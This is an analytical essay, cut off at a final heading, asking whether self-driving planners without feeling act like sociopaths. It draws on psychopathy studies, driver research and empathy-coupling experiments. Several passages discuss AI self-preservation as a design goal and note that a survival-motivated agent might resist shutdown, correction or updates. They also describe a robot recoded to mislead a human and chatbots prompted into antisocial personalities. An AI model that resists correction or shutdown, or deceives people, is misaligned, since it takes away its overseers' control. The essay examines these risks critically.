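The Munich planner feels no distress when it calculates a high risk to a cyclist. Some neuroscientists think machines like this are dangerous. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing antisocial robots*, argue that research on artificial empathy has concentrated on recognizing feelings and performing sympathy, and has neglected affect. They think this neglect promotes sociopathic behaviour, and that preventing it requires machines that are artificially vulnerable and fully empathic. Writers on AI use "sociopath" and "psychopath" almost interchangeably, for someone who may read other people well but has little or no concern for their pain.

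The argument is about AI and robots in general. Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* presents a recent version from a paper co-written by Antonio Damasio and Jonas Kaplan of the University of Southern California. The article mentions self-driving cars only once, to point out that someone may have to reach a car to switch it off and may get there too late, so applying the argument to a car's planner requires further reasoning.

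### Four premises

Put together from these sources, the argument runs as follows:

1. A machine that represents other people's feelings without being moved by them resembles a sociopath, and will harm people when that serves its goals.
2. Nobody can write rules in advance for every situation the machine will meet.
3. Where the rules run out, only an agent with something of its own to lose will treat harm as bad.
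4. An agent that protects its own condition can come to treat harm to others as harm to itself.

If all four claims are true, an ethical rule layer can't make a car safe, and engineers should use affective grounding, which ties an agent's concern for others to internal states that matter to the agent itself. But someone could easily accept that rules are incomplete and still reject affective grounding.

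### Does a planner resemble a sociopath?

The neuroscientists worry about machines that have only cognitive empathy. *Towards Empathetic Planning* (2019), for example, uses formal logic to represent a person's beliefs and emotional state, so that a machine can plan how to help. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026), a review of empathy in robots, describes computational empathy as simulating an empathic response after recognizing someone's emotional state. Crable objects that human sociopaths also learn to respond to emotions in a purely intellectual way, and that this does little to stop them from hurting people.

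Nerantzi (2025), in *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*, examines how far AIs resemble psychopaths. The paper compares "subclinical" psychopaths, who lack empathy and remorse but are steady and strategic enough to succeed in an office job, with AIs that pick the best available action for a given goal. That description of AI fairly fits a planner with a cost function. Both the psychopaths and the AIs lack moral emotions such as guilt and compassion, and are good at finding means to an end.

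A psychopath is a conscious person who could in principle feel remorse, while there is not enough evidence to suggest that any AI feels anything. An AI also pursues goals that someone else set and that it can't reconsider. This second difference matters more for cars. A driver without empathy still wants to get home early or to humiliate the person who cut in, and in most people empathy helps to restrain such wants. A car's planning software has no such wants to restrain. If it crowds a cyclist, the cause is a number that an engineer chose and can change.

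This reply is only partly convincing, because an assigned goal can have the same effect as an appetite. In the earlier numerical example, a growing delay penalty made the car squeeze past the cyclist, as an impatient driver would.

So a weaker version of the first premise holds. A planner that is rewarded for progress and gives other people too little weight will sometimes drive as a selfish person would. But the obvious remedy is to increase that weight or add a hard constraint. A planner that gives other people enough weight also differs from a sociopath in the way that matters to the cyclist, because a sociopath knows about the cyclist's fear and gives it no weight.

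Some researchers try to identify something like intent in a machine without asking what it feels. *Artificial consciousness* (Chella, 2023) describes a simulation in which a program called ARCADIA drives a car that hits a pedestrian. In one version, the program is attending to the road ahead when the pedestrian walks into the car's path. In the other, it attends to the pedestrian and steers to keep the pedestrian in the centre. The researchers hold the program responsible only for the second collision. Engineers could look for the same difference in a planner's records, which would be better evidence of predatory driving than a lack of emotion.

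The disagreement rests on a distinction drawn in Philosophy Now's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*. An explicit ethical agent has general ethical principles that it adjusts to different situations, while a full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. An ethical rule layer aims at most to make a car an explicit ethical agent. The neuroscientists are in effect claiming that such an agent isn't safe until it has at least part of what makes a full one.

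### Cases that the rules miss

The second premise has the most support. Kaplan argues that a system flexible enough to do useful things its makers didn't anticipate can also do harmful ones. Even the 200 or so rules that nuTonomy's engineers expected to need for one city or state would leave gaps. A rule that everyone accepts can also be hard for a machine to apply. Chella makes this point about robots that check each action against the laws of war, and it applies equally to the German requirement not to bother other people more than is unavoidable.

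But an ethical rule layer can use a risk formula instead of a list of situations. The formula applies to any arrangement of road users, which is why Geisslinger's planner needed no rule about scooters. The premise therefore counts more against long lists of specific rules than against general principles.

General principles are also incomplete, because a formula leaves out anything nobody thought to measure. For example, a self-driving car might merge into a funeral procession between the hearse and the family. Even if it kept a safe distance, delayed nobody and broke no rule in its software, most people would find this offensive. A human driver would probably avoid doing it, and the neuroscientists would attribute that to the driver's feelings.

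Considerate driving depends largely on recognizing the situation. A kind driver who didn't know what a hearse was would merge into a funeral procession just as readily as an unfeeling one. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Railton (2020) defines sensitivity to ethical concerns as a reliable capacity to detect the ethically relevant features of a situation and respond appropriately. The definition doesn't mention feeling, and it leaves open how a machine might acquire the capacity.

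One reason Damasio thinks feeling helps people to respond is the case of his patient Elliott, which Nerantzi retells. Elliott, a businessman, became emotionally numb after a tumour and surgery damaged his frontal lobe. He could still reason but struggled with trivial decisions, such as choosing a doctor's appointment. Damasio concluded that Elliott could no longer assign different values to his options, which left his decision-making landscape "hopelessly flat".

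A planner doesn't have this problem, because its cost function is designed to give each option a different value. Those values may be wrong in situations the engineers never imagined, but feelings can also be wrong in unfamiliar situations. Kaplan's warning about flexible systems applies equally to those that have feelings.

### A body to protect

The third premise comes from homeostasis, the regulation that keeps an organism's temperature, energy and other bodily states within the range it needs to survive. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) argue that an intelligent machine should likewise have self-preservation as its overarching goal. Drawing on soft robotics, they propose machines that regulate themselves in this way and have an equivalent of feeling. As Chella explains the proposal, a disturbance that pushes the machine away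 from its stable state would be like a bad feeling, and a return towards that state would be like a good one.

The basic calculation is simple. If h is an internal state and h* its target, the machine's need is

d(h) = |h* − h|

and an action earns a reward equal to the amount by which it reduces d. For example, if the target for battery charge is 0.8 and the current charge is 0.5, the need is 0.3. Charging to 0.7 cuts it to 0.1 and earns 0.2. Crable reports that the variables in Damasio's version would represent the machine's "integrity" or "health", that undesired actions would upset them, and that Damasio has received a US patent for the idea.

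A car built to protect its own body would have the wrong priorities. Hitting a cyclist hardly affects a car, so it would give a lot of weight to avoiding trucks and very little to avoiding cyclists. It would closely resemble the selfish planner in Geisslinger's tests.

Man and Damasio combine self-preservation with empathy. According to the blog post *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence* (2019), they propose two rules for robots, "Feel good" and "Feel empathy". This makes the blogger uneasy, having taken comfort in AI's lack of a survival instinct. If the first rule creates a new danger, safety depends heavily on the second one working.

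### From self-protection to care

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, try to explain how concern for others could develop from self-protection, as the fourth premise requires. Their agent is part of the world it acts in, so events can damage its sensors, limbs and decision-making software. Some damage is irreversible. The worst outcome is a terminal state, in which nothing the agent does makes any difference.

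An agent that wants to stay far from terminal states for a long time should keep its options open. The paper measures this with empowerment, which is roughly how much influence an agent's actions have over what happens next. In the simplest case, where every action has a certain result, empowerment is

E = log₂(number of different outcomes the agent can bring about)

A car that can reach eight different positions has an empowerment of 3 bits. If traffic boxes it in so that it can reach only two, it has 1 bit, and if it is wrecked it has none.

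Other agents can widen or narrow these options. When agents depend on each other, an agent that helps its neighbours stay capable also protects its own future. The paper adds that no agent fully controls even its own body, so the boundary between self and others isn't fixed. An agent may come to treat reliable partners as part of itself, and so look after them.

This theoretical argument depends on agents needing each other enough, and in traffic they often don't. Two drivers merging on a motorway need each other's cooperation, but a robotaxi may pass a cyclist once and never meet them again. A cyclist ahead limits the car's options, so a car that maximized its own empowerment would have a reason to push past.

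Fines and bad publicity make a robotaxi company's future depend on how its cars treat cyclists. But a sociopath also responds to punishment, so this kind of dependence doesn't produce the care that the argument's proponents expect.

In practice, designers may have to supply the link themselves, as Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, did by making one agent's well-being depend directly on another's. The agent's total need then becomes

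d_total = d(h_self) + κ d(h_other)

where κ sets how strongly the other's condition affects the agent. This makes κ an other-regarding weight. Written out like this, affective grounding adds a term for other people to the agent's objective, as the Munich team did with risk. It may still have an advantage if concern learned through internal states carries over better to new situations, but the formula can't tell us whether it does.

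### Is feeling necessary at all?

In *The human biological advantage over AI*, Stewart (2024) defends a stronger version of the third premise. Stewart argues that ethics has to rest on the experience of pain, fear and love, that this experience requires a central nervous system, and that nobody can manufacture or simulate such a system. A machine might behave lovingly because it calculated that this served its goals, but it could change course within "a single processing cycle". Stewart also cites the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who holds that someone must have felt pain to understand what it means to inflict it.

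If Stewart is right, the neuroscientists' remedy of integrity variables and soft sensors will fail along with the engineers' rules. But the argument relies heavily on how people come to know that murder is wrong, which doesn't rule out other ways of learning it. Some philosophers whom Nerantzi discusses think that even psychopaths can reach a deep moral understanding by means other than empathy.

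A machine might instead produce convincing signs of emotion. People also rely on appearances, since they can't observe each other's feelings directly. Stewart replies that psychopaths are dangerous because they can imitate empathy. This is a serious worry about a chatbot that offers comfort, but less so about a car, which doesn't need a cyclist's trust before overtaking, and the cyclist can judge how it overtakes.

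### Empathy favours whoever is close

Even if engineers could give a car real empathy, it might not treat people fairly. The psychologist Paul Bloom compares empathy to a spotlight that picks out one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. In *Against Empathy* (2016), he argues that empathy favours people who are nearby, attractive or similar to us, and that it responds poorly to the number of people affected. The philosopher Jesse Prinz also thinks empathy is too biased to guide morality. But he holds that other emotions, such as guilt and anger, are central to moral judgement, so his objection doesn't support building a machine without any feelings.

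Empathy could bias a self-driving car toward its passengers, because the car may detect their distress more fully than that of people outside. Suppose a late passenger has a distress level of 5 and a cyclist frightened by the car behind has a level of 10. If a cabin camera picks up all of the passenger's distress but the outside sensors pick up only a fifth of the cyclist's, the car registers 5 for the passenger and 2 for the cyclist. A car acting on empathy would then lean toward overtaking, although the cyclist is twice as distressed.

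Designers could correct for this by counting everyone's distress equally, however well the sensors detect it. They would be right to do so, but the fairness would then come from a rule about how to use empathy, so the machine would still need an ethical rule layer.

### Solve cooperation or copy people?

In *Ethics for Robots* (2018), Derek Leben rejects copying human moral psychology. He argues that our moral sense evolved because it helped self-interested individuals cooperate, but that it does this imperfectly, so engineers should try to solve the problem of cooperation directly.

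On a street narrowed by parked cars, two drivers approaching from opposite ends each want to go first, but if both go, they get stuck in the middle. A convention that the driver nearer the gap goes first solves the problem, and it works equally well if neither driver feels anything.

Cooperation between self-interested agents is less helpful to people who have little to bargain with. A cyclist can't do much to a car, so a simple exchange of favours won't get the cyclist much room on the road. Leben addresses this with Rawls's maximin principle, which makes the worst-off person's outcome as good as possible. Maximin did badly on its own in Geisslinger's tests, but that version ignored how likely each harm was, and Leben's approach doesn't have to.

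In *Moral Robots*, Scheutz and Malle (2017) compare philosophical theories, law and human-like moral competence as sources of ethics for machines. They point out that philosophers still don't agree on which theory is correct, which is also a problem for Leben.

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* takes the opposite approach to Leben's, starting from people's innate social and moral drives. Its reasoning is that if humans can act in ways that lead to a good future, sufficiently human-like machines probably can too. The post is about hypothetical machines with general, brain-like intelligence, whose tasks nobody can list in advance. The reasoning is less persuasive for a planner that only has to drive, and these drives don't stop some human drivers from tailgating cyclists.

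### If the car could suffer

A machine that could suffer would create a moral problem of its own. Novelli notes in *Psychopathic Killer Robots!* that under many moral theories, an AI with conscious experiences would have moral standing, although nobody can directly observe whether an AI has such experiences. Chella reports that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger wants a moratorium on artificial consciousness research until 2050 because conscious machines might suffer. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson thinks building a machine with moral standing may be possible but is neither necessary nor desirable.

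At present, engineers can program a self-driving car to wreck itself to spare a pedestrian a bruise, and only the car's owner has grounds to object. If the car could feel the damage, it would become another possible victim in the trolley problem. Its planning software would then have to give its suffering some weight, which could leave the pedestrian less protected.

Chella mentions proposals for conscious machines that don't suffer, or suffer less. But under the third premise, a machine must have something to lose, and it is unclear how much it has to lose if damage never feels bad. Engineers could avoid any question of cruelty by using internal variables that involve no experience, but the car would then represent harm without feeling it, which was the neuroscientists' original complaint.

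Torrance observes in *Will Robots Need Their Own Ethics?* that if we see robots as tools, like cars, robot ethics is only about our own responsibilities. There is a good case for continuing to see cars as tools.

### Changing one line of code

Whoever controls a machine can change its goals. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), Vanderelst and Winfield tested how hard this is using two 60 cm humanoid robots. One stood in for a human playing a guessing game and walked towards one of two buttons on the floor without knowing which was correct. The other knew the answer and had an "Ethical Layer", a program that predicts the results of possible actions and checks them against ethical rules.

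About once a second, the Ethical Layer compared five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing at either button. It predicted where both robots would end up and scored each position by

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

where d is the distance in metres from the wrong button. A player standing on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and one a metre or more away scores almost 1.

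The original robot picked the action with the best score for the player. When the player headed for the wrong button, it waved its arms and pointed at the right one. Vanderelst and Winfield then changed one line of code:

- With the robot's own score in place of the player's, it walked to the correct button itself and ignored the player.
- With the player's score multiplied by −1, it pointed the player towards the wrong button, although it gained nothing from this.

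The predictions stayed the same throughout. Everything the robot needed to help the player also enabled it to do harm. Vanderelst and Winfield add that a better understanding of people's weaknesses and emotions would give unscrupulous designers more to exploit.

This was a small demonstration with an unusually simple ethical rule, and a planner with several constraints and a separate supervisor would be harder to corrupt. The likelier abuse on the road is also much milder than a car programmed to chase pedestrians: a company could give slightly less weight to other people's risk to shorten its trips. Passengers and bystanders might never notice, since even a fully selfish planner is hard to tell from an ethical one in most scenes.

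Vanderelst and Winfield considered making robots check their ethical rules with a secure server and shut down if the check failed. They doubted that this would stop a determined designer or hacker and concluded that preventing misuse requires regulation and law.

Affective grounding is open to the same attack. If someone sets κ to zero, the machine protects only itself, and if they make it negative, other people's distress improves the machine's own state, which could fairly be called sadism. A single change could therefore make a machine with feelings worse than a sociopath.

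A defender could answer that learned concern might be spread throughout a neural network, with no single line to edit. That might make it harder to remove, but learned behaviour isn't always hard to reverse. Crable describes work by Roshni Lulla, a doctoral student who found that a little prompting gave chatbots antisocial personalities, while strongly pro-social prompts made them only neutral. These chatbots had no affective grounding, so the result is at most weak evidence about machines that have it.

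The 2025 paper acknowledges that an agent motivated to survive might resist shutdown or correction, but suggests that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous. A car that resisted tampering might also resist a software update meant to fix its driving. An inspector can at least read a plain weight in a cost function, so on present evidence affective grounding looks no safer against misuse and harder to correct.

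### Testing the premises

Whether to call a planner a "sociopath" is partly a matter of definition, but the claim that agents who understand others without being moved by them do more harm can be tested. Researchers could test it on people by comparing drivers who know the rules equally well but differ in affective empathy. For machines, they could give several planners the same predictions about other road users, vary only how much weight each planner gives to those users' interests, and run the planners in traffic that reacts to them.

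Any list of rules has gaps, but how much harm they cause is an empirical question. Testers could keep a car's rules unchanged, let it drive in new places, and ask observers to identify anti-social behaviour. They would then need to separate cases that no rule covered from cases where the car had a suitable rule but failed to see the hazard or apply the rule. Only the cases that no rule covered would support the neuroscientists' argument.

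If treating harm as bad means feeling bad about it, the claim about having something to lose is true by definition, and no crash record could count against it. If it means reliably avoiding harm, the claim can be tested. Engineers could train two planners to give the same weight to other people's risk, but give only one of them internal states to protect. The claim predicts that this planner will treat people better in situations absent from both planners' training.

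Researchers could test whether an agent that protects itself comes to care about others by pairing a vulnerable agent with someone who can neither help nor hurt it, such as a cyclist the car will never meet again. The test would leave out any built-in link between their states. Researchers could also ask a second team to try to make each design harm the people it should protect, and record how much work that takes.

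## Studies of people who know the rules but lack empathy

Neuroscientists who call unfeeling machines sociopathic rely on the claim that a person can know the rules, understand others well, and still hurt them because their suffering doesn't matter to him. Psychologists have tested parts of this claim, often on prisoners. The prison studies don't involve driving, and studies of drivers seldom measure empathy, so applying either to self-driving cars requires care.

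Most of the prison research uses the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised. According to Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster*, the checklist has 20 items, each scored from 0 to 2. The cutoff for psychopathy is usually 25 or 30 out of 40.

### Hitting people and wearing pyjamas

In the 1970s, the psychologist Elliot Turiel began to show that small children treat what he called moral rules, such as the one against hitting, differently from conventional ones, such as the one against wearing pyjamas to school. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, most children understand by their fourth birthday that a teacher's permission would make it fine to wear pyjamas but not to hit someone. Traffic law contains both kinds of rule. A government could change which side of the road people drive on, but it couldn't make it right to frighten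 cyclists by driving at them.

James Blair (1995) put questions of this kind to ten psychopathic and ten other inmates, all in prison on charges of murder or manslaughter. The other inmates answered much as ordinary adults do, but the psychopathic inmates gave the same answers about both kinds of rule. Several philosophers concluded that psychopathic people don't really grasp moral wrongness. *Psychopaths and blame* (Levy, 2013) describes this view, on which psychopathic people see no more reason to avoid hurting someone than to avoid parking on a double yellow line.

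The details don't fit this reading well. Blair's psychopathic inmates treated breaches of etiquette like hitting, rather than the reverse, and tended to deny that any authority could make breaking a rule acceptable. Blair attributed this to prisoners wanting to seem reformed because they hoped for release. Someone who sincerely viewed rules this way would be an unusually law-abiding driver.

The test may also be unreliable. The philosopher David Shoemaker points out that Blair's version depends partly on how serious an act seems. In a study he cites, ordinary children stopped distinguishing moral from conventional rules when the examples were equally serious.

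Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, gave 109 offenders a list of acts and asked them to identify the half that were wrong regardless of the rules. Telling the offenders that only half the acts fit this description removed the temptation to condemn them all. The offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict how accurately they sorted the acts.

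Levy thinks this version was too easy. Knowing how many acts belonged in each group helped the offenders sort them, and they were now asked what most people think instead of what they themselves think. An anthropologist can report which acts a society condemns without condemning them too. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in the results, as one would expect if the offenders were working out a pattern. Total scores on the checklist made no difference, but offenders with higher scores on its emotional items did worse.

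This objection matters a great deal when deciding whether to blame a prisoner, but less when judging how a car drives. A cyclist needs the car to identify what people consider wrong and avoid doing it, whether or not anything in its software amounts to moral agreement.

Levy also gives an example of how poorly the distinction between moral and conventional rules matches the harm people do. Pinching someone breaks a moral rule, but it is plausibly less serious than parking across a motorway entrance in the rush hour, which breaks a convention. Conventions such as queueing matter morally because people plan around them. Much anti-social driving breaks conventions that other people rely on, so an engineer who ranked every moral rule above every conventional one could still build a car that drives very inconsiderately.

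### Right answers and bad behaviour

*Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) compared how 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men in the Netherlands responded to 21 dilemmas. Some dilemmas involved direct physical harm, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that would kill five people. Others involved impersonal harm, such as flipping a switch to divert the trolley. All three groups accepted impersonal harm more readily than direct physical harm, and the groups' answers did not differ significantly.

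During a stress test, levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose in the other two groups but not significantly in the psychopathic offenders. Cima and colleagues concluded that people don't need normal social emotions to judge such dilemmas, and that psychopathic people understand right and wrong but don't care.

The study gives better evidence that the psychopathic men understood moral rules than that they didn't care about them. The researchers measured judgements and hormones, but inferred the men's indifference from their crimes and flat emotional responses. In four of the 11 dilemmas where the harm would benefit other people, the psychopathic group was 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to approve of the harm, but the group had only 14 people, so it is hard to tell whether such gaps are real.

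The non-psychopathic offenders are also a problem for the idea that feeling keeps people from doing harm. Their stress responses were normal, yet 35% of them had committed murder and 48% a sexual offence, compared with 29% and 36% of the psychopathic group.

Larger collections of data also show little difference in moral judgement. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies of 4,376 people. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with atypical answers to sacrificial dilemmas and at 0.10 with atypical moral reasoning. Squaring these correlations shows that psychopathy accounted for less than 3% of the variation in the answers and 1% in the reasoning. The "atypical" answer was to sacrifice one person to save several, which is what most of the virtual drivers in Faulhaber and colleagues' experiment did.

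But sacrificial dilemmas may be the wrong test. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that they test abstract principles rather than judgements about causing distress. When the researchers asked about physical harm and emotional distress separately, psychopathic traits did affect people's judgements. Anti-social driving includes frightening people, and a driver who would never run over a cyclist might still see nothing wrong with scaring one.

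According to Levy, people with high psychopathy scores are less concerned than others about harm and fairness, but roughly as concerned about authority and loyalty. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, describes a model that separates three influences on people's answers to moral dilemmas: consequences, moral norms and a general preference for doing nothing. People with more psychopathic traits consistently give less weight to norms, but findings about consequences vary.

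In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, people with high levels of these traits differed from others in what they said they would do, but not in what they thought acceptable. That would fit the idea that they know the rules but don't care about them. However, Cima and colleagues also asked people what they would do, and found no difference.

In a 2013 survey of this research, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schaich Borg and Sinnott-Armstrong concluded that any deficits in psychopathic people's moral judgement "seem subtle" compared with their behaviour. That conclusion still seems to fit the evidence.

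### Do psychopathic offenders lack empathy?

The comparison with machines also assumes that psychopathic people lack empathy, which is in doubt. Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues (2025), whose review Palo Alto University summarizes, collected 66 studies that tested the empathy of 5,711 people assessed with the checklist. Of the 1,672 effects in these studies, 89% were not statistically significant. Null results were more common in the studies with more statistical power (89%) than in those with less (81%), even though small studies often miss real differences.

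Counting significant results doesn't measure how large an effect is. About 11% of the effects in the review were significant, roughly twice what chance would produce at the usual threshold. Many of the tests were also questionnaires, which a manipulative person can answer however he likes. In wider samples, psychopathic traits tend to go with weaker affective empathy. Still, the review is a good reason not to assume that a prisoner with a high psychopathy score can't feel for others.

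The checklist also mixes several traits. In *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance*, Song, Jones and colleagues write that it puts lack of empathy in one factor and impulsivity and irresponsibility in another. Some items count antisocial acts such as juvenile delinquency, so saying that people with high scores behave badly is partly circular.

Marshall, Watts and colleagues (2017) tried to avoid this problem in *An examination of psychopathy's relationship with two indices of moral judgment* by giving 191 students questionnaires that put less emphasis on crime. Scores on a scale for selfish, uncaring and manipulative attitudes correlated at −0.29 with advanced moral reasoning. Scores on a scale for coldheartedness correlated at only −0.08, which wasn't statistically significant. These results come from one sample of students, but they suggest that selfishness may matter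 more than coldness.

### The argument from autism

Kennett's *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002) discusses autistic people, whom researchers have often described as lacking empathy. If lack of empathy explains the psychopath's amorality, autistic people should be amoral too, and it is far from clear that they are. Kennett observes, in a passage quoted in *Psychopathy, Mindreading, and Moral Responsibility* (2010), that some autistic people compensate and become "conscientious, though often clumsy, moral agents". Explicit rules and a strong wish to do the right thing give them some of the guidance that others get from empathy. Autistic children also distinguish moral rules from conventions on Turiel's test.

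Kennett concludes that this favours Kant's account of morality, based on reason and duty, over Hume's, based on feeling. If Kennett is right, rules can guide people to behave well even when they have little empathy, and the neuroscientists have generalized from the wrong people.

But the difficulty researchers most often associate with autism is with cognitive empathy, the ability to read other people. Someone with this difficulty may miss a cyclist's nervous glance and still be upset to learn that the cyclist was afraid. The people Kennett describes may be conscientious partly because they feel for others, so their example can't show that rules work without that feeling.

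Other philosophers have used autism to argue that empathy is necessary. According to *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020), Barnbaum holds that autistic people lack moral capacity altogether, while Nathan Stout makes the milder claim that they struggle with the fine-grained features of moral judgement. The author, who writes as an autistic person, objects that the evidence for an empathy deficit is weak. Barnbaum's view is also hard to reconcile with the children who passed Turiel's test.

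In cars, difficulty in reading people and indifference to them lead to different mistakes. A car that predicts pedestrians badly may stop in awkward places or fail to leave a gap that someone obviously wanted, and better prediction would help. But a car whose objective gives pedestrians no weight might use better prediction to squeeze past them more efficiently.

### What makes drivers aggressive

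Studies of drivers mostly measure traits other than empathy, though *Surfing in the streets* (2023) cites two that address it more directly. Panayiotou found that lack of empathy was associated with more self-reported violations, but studied only men in military service. Haapasalo found that 83% of psychopathic convicts had sentences for traffic offences, compared with 89% of other convicts. The difference wasn't significant, and both rates were so high that there was little room for psychopathy to raise them.

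Thrill-seeking and disregard for rules are more clearly linked to bad driving. *Effects of personality traits on bus drivers' prosocial and aggressive behaviours* (2023) summarizes research in which drivers who scored higher for sensation-seeking, anger and normlessness (roughly, the belief that breaking rules is fine if it gets results) drove more aggressively and committed more violations. More altruistic professional drivers committed fewer violations, which gives some support to the idea that concern for others restrains drivers.

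*Association between psychological symptoms and illegal driving behaviors* covers about 3,100 private car drivers in China. Hostility was a symptom in 4.8% of drivers with no traffic violation, 10.5% of those with one type of violation and 16.8% of those with more than one. About 31% of the hostile drivers had a violation, compared with 13% of the rest.

That is a large difference, but it isn't specific to hostility. About 34% of the drivers with obsessive-compulsive symptoms had a violation, and all ten symptoms in the study were related to violations. Many kinds of distress may make people drive worse, or getting into trouble with the police may distress them.

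Research on driving anger separates what drivers feel from what they do. *Expressing Anger Is More Dangerous than Feeling Angry when Driving* found that anger was associated with speeding but not with the number of accidents, and that the way drivers expressed their anger was more dangerous than feeling it. In *Driving Anger, Aberrant Driving Behaviors, and Road Crash Risk*, anger affected crash risk entirely through aberrant driving. The researchers therefore think drivers could avoid crashes either by becoming less angry about hostile gestures and being held up, or by driving better while angry.

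Anger isn't always selfish, either. In *The Path to Driving Aggression and Crash Risk*, Zhai and Öztürk (2025) surveyed Chinese drivers to test a questionnaire that covers anger at danger posed by others. A driver who sees a van nearly hit a cyclist might get angry, partly out of empathy for the cyclist, and endanger everyone else by chasing the van.

So dangerous drivers often feel too much emotion. A self-driving car's planning software doesn't get angry, and the comparison with sociopaths leaves out this advantage.

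### From people to planners

Even if the checklist identifies people without empathy, it doesn't show that their lack of empathy causes the harm. *Rational, emotional, or both* found that different components of psychopathy predict opposite decisions in moral dilemmas, so a total score can't isolate the effect of any one component. To isolate the effect of lacking empathy, researchers would need to study people who lack it but are patient, cautious and unselfish, and such people are probably rare in prison studies.

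A planner could be much like that. It has no feelings, but its design determines whether it acts as if it were selfish or impulsive.

| Trait in a driver | What could have a similar effect in a planner |
|---|---|
| Self-interest | A high weight on progress and a low one on other people's risk |
| Impulsiveness | A planning period too short to reveal the danger |
| Anger at being held up | A delay penalty that keeps growing |
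| Thrill-seeking | A reward for speed for its own sake |

Geisslinger's simulations of overtaking showed the effects of a short planning period and a heavy penalty for driving slowly. Engineers can correct these faults without giving the car feelings.

People can also break a rule knowingly. Someone who tailgates to intimidate another driver usually knows the rule about following distance but cares more about intimidating them than obeying it. A conventional planner has no separate stage for understanding a rule and then deciding whether to follow it.

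A self-driving car may pass a cyclist too closely because its planner gives more weight to saving time than to leaving enough space, because its training never taught the rule properly, or because its perception software missed the cyclist. The badly chosen weight is closest to indifference, since the planner has the right information but gives it little weight. Missing the cyclist is more like a human driver being blinded by the sun, because more concern would not have prevented the error.

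A learned model that handles both language and driving might answer every question about the Highway Code correctly and still drive too close to cyclists, because training can shape its answers and its steering differently. In the prison studies, men who had done terrible things gave ordinary answers to moral dilemmas. A model's good answers are likewise weak evidence that it will drive well.

A better test is to see whether the car still obeys a rule when doing so conflicts with another goal, such as arriving on time. Engineers could put the same car behind the same cyclist many times, vary how late it is running, and measure whether it leaves a smaller gap as the delay grows. If it does, they should change the objective or the training. The studies of people give no reason to think that a car must feel something to keep its distance. At most, they show that knowing the rules isn't enough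 to stop someone with strong motives to break them, and a planner has such motives only if its objective or training supplies them.

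## Experiments that build a counterpart of empathy into machines

Engineers can give a machine a motive to help other people as easily as a motive to hurry. Some researchers have done this with simulated creatures that must maintain their energy, hoping to reproduce affective empathy. Others use nearly the same formulas to put other drivers' interests directly into a car's objective, but make no claim about feeling.

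### Sharing food

Yoshida and Man modelled the first of their three simulated worlds on research in which a capuchin monkey with food shared it through a mesh with a neighbour that had none. In the simulation, one agent, the possessor, has food, and its partner can only wait. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step, and only food restores it. At each step the possessor either eats or passes food to the partner. The episode ends if either agent stays low for ten steps.

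The possessor learns by trial and error. Its reward is again the fall in its unmet need, or drive. An agent's own drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.0 when it is low. Yoshida and Man compared four conditions:

| Condition | Possessor observes the partner's energy | Partner's need enters the possessor's drive |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Cognitive | Yes | No |
| Affective | No | Yes |
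| Full | Yes | Yes |

Yoshida and Man trained 20 agents in each condition. The affective and full conditions used the coupling formula, D = D_self + w D_partner, with a weight w of 0.5. In the none and cognitive conditions, the possessor rarely passed food and the episodes stayed short. In the affective and full conditions, both agents kept their energy up for a long time. The affective possessor couldn't tell when its partner was hungry, so it passed food very often, while the full possessor passed it mainly when the partner needed it. A car that gave weight to pedestrians' needs but couldn't tell who wanted to cross might similarly stop for everyone near a kerb.

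Simple arithmetic explains the results. An agent that always eats keeps its energy high, while one that passes food runs a 10% risk of dropping to low, so sharing never serves the possessor's own needs. When the possessor's energy is high, the partner's is low and w is 0.5, passing food cuts the partner's drive by about 2.9, which lowers the possessor's total by 1.47. The possessor's own risk raises that total by only 0.29 on average. Over a single step, sharing is worthwhile whenever w is above 0.1.

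It is unsurprising that the cognitive condition failed, because the partner's energy barely affected the possessor's reward. The experiment illustrates that information alone doesn't give a machine a motive, but it doesn't show that a machine needs anything like feeling to have one.

In the second world, the possessor has to fetch food from one end of a row and carry it to a partner trapped at the other. In the third, two agents roam a field, and either can have an accident or run so low on energy that it can't move until the other brings food. Again, agents helped each other only when their drives were coupled.

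The third world is the most informative because each agent may later need the other, and Christov-Moore and colleagues expect such dependence to lead to care. It didn't lead to care here, though the test conditions were unfavorable to their theory. At each step, an agent had a 1 in 2,000 chance of an accident, and the training gave a reward 500 steps away less than 1% of the weight of an immediate one. The theory concerns agents that plan far ahead, and these agents had little reason to do that.

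In these worlds, the simulation gave the possessor its partner's exact energy level or built that level into its drive. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) replaced this with outward signs. Each agent's internal state produced five visible numbers that served as a crude facial expression. The possessor learned to infer its own state from its own expressions, then used the same method to infer its partner's state. As these inferences improved, it learned to help. The method relies on both agents expressing need in the same way. A car and a cyclist don't, so the car would have to learn the signs of a cyclist's fear from data about cyclists.

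### A smaller version with the formula in view

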